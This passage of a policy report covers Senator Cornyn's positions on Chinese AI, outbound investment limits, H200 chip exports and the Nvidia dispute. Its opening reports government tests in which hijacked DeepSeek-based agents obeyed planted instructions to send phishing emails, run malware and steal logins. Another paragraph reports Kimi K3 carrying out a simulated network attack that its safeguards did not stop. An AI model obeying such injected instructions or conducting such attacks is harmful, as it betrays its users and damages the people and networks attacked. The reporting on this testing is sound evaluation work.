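- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.
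- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The result on hijacking matters most for Cornyn's idea of building on DeepSeek. An agent that can read and act on a company's email is dangerous if a stranger's message can take it over, and running the weights in Texas doesn't reduce that risk. A developer can limit what the agent can do, but that also makes it less useful.

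The tests strongly support the letter's complaint about weak safety but offer much less support for its charge that DeepSeek works for the Chinese state. NIST's summary doesn't report a backdoor, and tests of a model's answers can't establish whether the company gives user data to the military or how it got its chips. The center now has a new name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists backdoors in adversaries' systems among the things the center is supposed to evaluate.

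Lutnick said the results showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His department promotes American AI as well as testing it, so its findings call for some caution, but its testers have also published results favorable to DeepSeek. In 2025 they found that an American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified as OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, cost 35 percent less to use than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By May 2026 the comparison had mostly reversed. CAISI (2026) found that the new DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a similar OpenAI model on five of seven tests. Across all seven, it ranged from 53 percent less expensive to 41 percent more. These figures reflect the prices that developers charge, so they don't test DeepSeek's original claim about the cost of making R1.

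### Chinese models in late 2026

DeepSeek no longer makes the strongest Chinese open-weight model. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and released its weights on 4 November. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index at launch. Raschka calculates that it was 64 days behind the best proprietary models when the weights came out, about half the delay of DeepSeek's R1. On 3 December it still led the open-weight models, but it had fallen 93 days behind the best proprietary ones.

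Other measurements put Chinese or open-weight models further behind. Epoch AI, a research group, found in mid-2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, but DeepSeek's own results implied about two. The choice of tests explains part of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* finds a larger gap on private tests than on public ones, and CAISI's evaluation included tests that developers couldn't see in advance.

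Chinese models can do damage even when they lag behind American ones. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described how British and American testers had Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one might be harder to break into. Still, keeping Chinese models out of American offices wouldn't stop an attacker elsewhere from downloading one.

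American companies have meanwhile done what Cornyn hoped for, though perhaps on a larger scale than he expected. In July 2026 Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Lutnick that he was concerned they were "increasingly relying on Chinese AI models" (Senator Tom Cotton's office, *Cotton to Lutnick*, 2026). The companies have a practical reason to do so, because in early December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the leading proprietary models by Raschka's measure, twice as far behind as Kimi. A company that wants the most capable model it can run on its own machines will therefore probably choose a Chinese one.

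Cornyn doesn't appear to have commented publicly on Kimi or on DeepSeek's later models, so it is unclear whether he still thinks an open Chinese model is good news.

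## Limits on American investment and chip exports to China

Cornyn called one half of his policy running faster, which includes subsidies for fabs. The other half is slowing China down, and there he has concentrated on limiting American investment in Chinese firms. On 21 July 2025 he told the Senate that American companies were putting billions of dollars into Chinese firms working on AI and quantum computing. He asked what good it does to raise defense spending if Americans also invest in "the arsenal of our number-one strategic adversary". His office published excerpts as *Cornyn Throws Down the Gauntlet on Outbound Investment to Counter China* (2025).

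His remedy was the Foreign Investment Guardrails to Help Thwart (FIGHT) China Act, which he had introduced that March. It would ban American investment in certain Chinese technologies and make investors report deals in others. His 2023 disclosure measure with Bob Casey never became law, and he said that this time he was "not willing to take no for an answer".

Cornyn also said it was time for Americans "to stop investing in China's military", but he didn't explain how AI companies are connected to the armed forces. Part of the connection is Beijing's military-civil fusion strategy, which Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* describes as an effort to break down barriers between China's commercial sector and its military. Some civilian AI work therefore probably reaches the military, but not every investment in a Chinese AI company necessarily does.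 The amount Americans invested is also uncertain, because the $40 billion that Cornyn cited in 2023 was the full value of funding rounds they joined, and the Georgetown researchers couldn't tell how much of it came from them.

### What the investment law does

Some of these investments were already illegal when Cornyn spoke. President Biden ordered limits in August 2023, and a Treasury Department rule took effect on 2 January 2025, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Another firm's summary, Arnold & Porter's *National Defense Authorization Act Introduces New Outbound Investment Regime* (2025), sets out how the rule treats AI. Americans may not invest in a Chinese company's development of an AI system that

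- is exclusively for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or
- takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train (10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences, such as DNA).

Below those limits, investors must report a deal if the system has any military, intelligence or surveillance purpose, if its developer intends it for cybersecurity or for controlling robots, or if training takes more than 10²³ operations.

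The limit for a ban is high. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a word or part of one. The model from which DeepSeek made R1 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek says it trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the limit. Under this rule an American fund could probably have invested in the company that alarmed Washington, as long as it reported the deal.

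Cornyn's bill gave the program a firmer legal basis. The Senate added it to the defense bill (NDAA) by voice vote, as LaRoss (2025) reported in *Senate passes investment, export control measures in defense bill*. Trump signed the final version, renamed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, as part of the NDAA on 18 December 2025. It covers AI, advanced chips, quantum technology, high-performance computing and hypersonic systems. It also extends the limits beyond China to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro, but HSF Kramer doubts that this will matter much because US sanctions already apply to those countries.

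In *Cornyn, Cortez Masto, Colleagues' Outbound Investment Measures Signed into Law* (2025), Cornyn said the legislation "will prohibit and require notification of" certain investments. He was right about notification, but the law allows the Treasury to impose bans without requiring it to, as *Outbound Investment* (2025), a post on the DealLawyers.com blog, and the background notes in Cornyn's release both state. The existing bans stay in force until the Treasury writes new rules, which are due by 13 March 2027, about two months after Cornyn leaves the Senate. How strict the law is therefore depends on the Treasury, which will set the details, including any new computing limit for AI. The law expires after seven years.

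It also has a large exception for publicly traded securities and index funds. A separate part of the law allows, but doesn't require, the president to ban significant purchases of shares or debt in Chinese companies tied to defense or surveillance. Americans can therefore still own shares in a big listed Chinese technology company, and the profits that Jeffrey Ding told Cornyn about in 2023 can still return to the United States.

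Investors complain mainly about cost. The law covers what an investor knew or had reason to know, so a fund has to investigate the companies it backs and sometimes their owners. Congress responded by telling the Treasury to choose "the least burdensome alternative that achieves regulatory objectives" and to publish a database of companies the rules cover. The database will help, but Arnold & Porter notes that it won't be complete, so investors will still have to do their own checking.

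A more serious objection is that China may not need the money. DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that paid for its early work, so a ban on American investment wouldn't have stopped it. Biden's 2023 order gave another reason for limits, which is that American investors also bring management help, contacts and access to talent. This is a good reason to limit venture capital, where investors often advise the companies they back. It hardly applies to someone who buys a few listed shares, so the exception for public markets makes some sense.

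### From Blackwell to the H200

Cornyn has played a smaller part in the debate over chip sales. Before meeting Xi Jinping in the autumn of 2025, Trump said the talks would include Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line of AI chips. Members of both parties urged Trump not to let China have the chips, and he left the restrictions in place.

On 6 November 2025 Cornyn and seven other Republican senators thanked him in a letter. They praised his "foresight and wisdom in continuing to withhold America's most advanced semiconductors from Communist China", and said the decision would help America win the AI race. According to Nellis of Reuters, the other signers were Pete Ricketts, Tom Cotton, Roger Marshall, Jim Banks, Kevin Cramer, Lindsey Graham and Bill Hagerty.

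A month later, on 8 December, Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The Commerce Department followed in January 2026 with a rule requiring licence applicants to show that the sale won't reduce the chipmaking capacity available to American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the product. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the rule also excluded military users and restricted remote access to the chips.

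Cornyn doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the H200 decision. He signed the November letter, but it praised Trump for withholding the *most advanced* chips, and a senator could hold that view and still accept sales of the H200. His question about investment also applies to chips, though he doesn't seem to have made that connection publicly. If it makes little sense to buy weapons while paying for China's arsenal, it is hard to see why selling China the computing power would be better.

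### Whether to sell

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has made the best-known case for selling advanced chips to China. In December 2025 he said he supported export controls but that they hadn't slowed China's progress in AI (Brown, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators*). He wanted to offer China "the most competitive chips we can", because Chinese buyers wouldn't accept degraded ones. He also argues that the United States gains if the world's AI developers, including China's, build on American chips. Software written for one kind of chip takes work to move to another.

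Some House Republicans make the related argument that selling the H200 to China would make it rely on a powerful but second-tier chip that it can't make itself, which would give Washington some control over Chinese AI. Another reason for the sales is the money they bring to Nvidia and to the U.S. government, which takes a quarter of the revenue.

Nvidia benefits if Washington accepts these arguments. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reports on the company's campaign to win permission for the sales. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped a meeting with Huang in 2025 because he didn't consider him "an objective, credible source". Nvidia's interest in the outcome is a reason to check Huang's claims, but it doesn't make them false.

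The dependence argument has two problems. Washington can threaten to stop future sales, but the chips Chinese companies already have will keep working. Beijing can also limit China's dependence, and it seems unwilling to rely on American chips. According to a Reuters report cited by Nextgov, in January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that the H200 wasn't allowed into the country, and other officials told technology companies to buy it only when absolutely necessary.

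Opponents of the sales mainly worry about the Chinese military. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 that the H200 would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", from nuclear weapons to cyberattacks and drones. He said the rule's ban on military use would be very difficult or impossible to enforce. He has a point, since an inspector can count the chips in a data center but can't easily tell what every program running on them is for. Mast also worried that China would use the chips to put its own companies ahead of American ones.

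The evidence on smuggling helps both sides. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that by late November 2026 federal investigators were looking into further diversions and the Commerce Department had restricted seven Asian companies. Some chips still get past the controls, which weakens the claim that refusing a licence keeps them out of China. But buyers wouldn't take such risks if they could get equally good chips in China.

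Chinese AI companies have been trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing capacity outside China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). This suggests that China's own chips are still not good enough or not plentiful enough to replace Nvidia's for at least some of its developers.

Huang's claim that controls haven't slowed China is harder to test. Chinese developers have kept within a few months of the best American models, but nobody knows how close they would be with unlimited Nvidia chips. Some of their progress may also depend on smuggled or rented chips. If so, better enforcement could slow them more than the controls have so far. Cornyn asked in 2023 how well export controls were working, and there is still no firm answer. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies, according to documents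 Nash describes.

### The Nvidia dispute

In November 2026 the dispute turned to Nvidia. Reports linked Huang to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. US authorities suspect her of spying for China and the company of helping China get restricted chips. Beijing denies that she is a spy. Huang told House investigators he didn't believe she was a spy, according to the Associated Press' *Lawmakers accuse Nvidia CEO of 'willful blindness' to national security risks* (2026).

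Huang resigned on 12 November, and Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November, hours after Trump publicly urged it to. The board said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident that his return posed no national security risk. "No national security risk? Based on what?" Cornyn wrote on X, as Esposito (2026) reported in *GOP Senator Sounds Alarm...*.

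It was reasonable to ask, because the board had cited unnamed officials and given no evidence. On 3 December, Huang testified that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make administration officials available to reassure the board. That helps explain where the board's confidence may have come from, but not what the officials knew. A Justice Department official said the same day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That matters in fairness to Huang, but a person can be a security risk without having done anything wrong.

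Cornyn also shared a post by Newt Gingrich, a former Republican speaker of the House, who wrote that Congress "should really dig into this as a national security issue". Gingrich went much further than Cornyn had, presenting the spying allegation as fact and saying Huang had helped China get a huge number of advanced chips. Cornyn presumably shared the post to support an inquiry, but he didn't make those accusations in his own words.

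Congress had already begun to investigate. The House questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on 1 December, and he appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He thought the smuggling happened after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, who build them into systems for data centers and cloud companies. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China.

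Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked about companies that rent out computing power, possibly to users linked to China's military. Huang replied that the end users were "not my customers" and that identifying them was a real problem. Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help verify where its chips are, but Huang said some customers and countries might refuse it. Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, asked why he supported selling to China at all. Huang said older generations of American chips should be free to compete abroad if the government permits it, which Britt called "totally unacceptable".

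Huang's evidence gives Congress a reason to do more than require export licences, because he says the problems begin with later owners and renters of the chips, whom Nvidia may never deal with.

### The chip provisions in the next defense bill

Members of Congress pressed for four bills in November that deal with different parts of this problem. The descriptions below follow Reuters.

| Bill | What it would do | Gap it addresses |
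|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips | A president can loosen the controls |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track where advanced AI chips are | Smuggling after the first sale |
| Remote Access Security Act | Help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting data centers abroad | Chinese firms can use chips without importing them |
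| Match Act | Press US allies to restrict sales and maintenance of chipmaking equipment | China can build up its own production |

Supporters of the limits want to put them in the NDAA for fiscal 2027. A proposed amendment to the Senate version, S. 4784, already included ways to check for diverted chips and a ban on exporting certain very powerful chips to countries of concern, according to Mollenkamp (2026), *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*. House Speaker Mike Johnson also favored limits. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Senate Banking Committee Chair Tim Scott endorsed a set of chip bills for the first time on 3 December.

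Faisal (2026), drawing partly on Bloomberg, writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed before going into the package. Faisal counts three bills in the deal. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months but still let the government approve H200 sales case by case. The ban would change little at first, since the administration already blocks Blackwell sales to China. Its main effect would be to stop Trump from allowing them, as he otherwise could in the next round of talks with Xi.

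In early December Congress had not yet passed the package. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing, in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, wanted Congress to leave the chip limits out and warned against harming the American AI chip industry in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). A public opinion survey for the Reagan National Defense Forum found that 57 percent favored strict limits on selling China the most advanced chips and 36 percent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican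 Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026).

No public statement by Cornyn on these provisions has turned up. Banks named himself, Dave McCormick, Cotton and Ricketts, but not Cornyn, as the senators whose chip legislation was in the bill. A ban on Blackwell sales would fit the letter Cornyn signed in November 2025, but in that letter he and his colleagues thanked Trump for a decision that the ban would no longer leave to him. Even a vote for the final bill wouldn't reveal much about Cornyn's view of these provisions, because the bill also authorizes the entire military budget.
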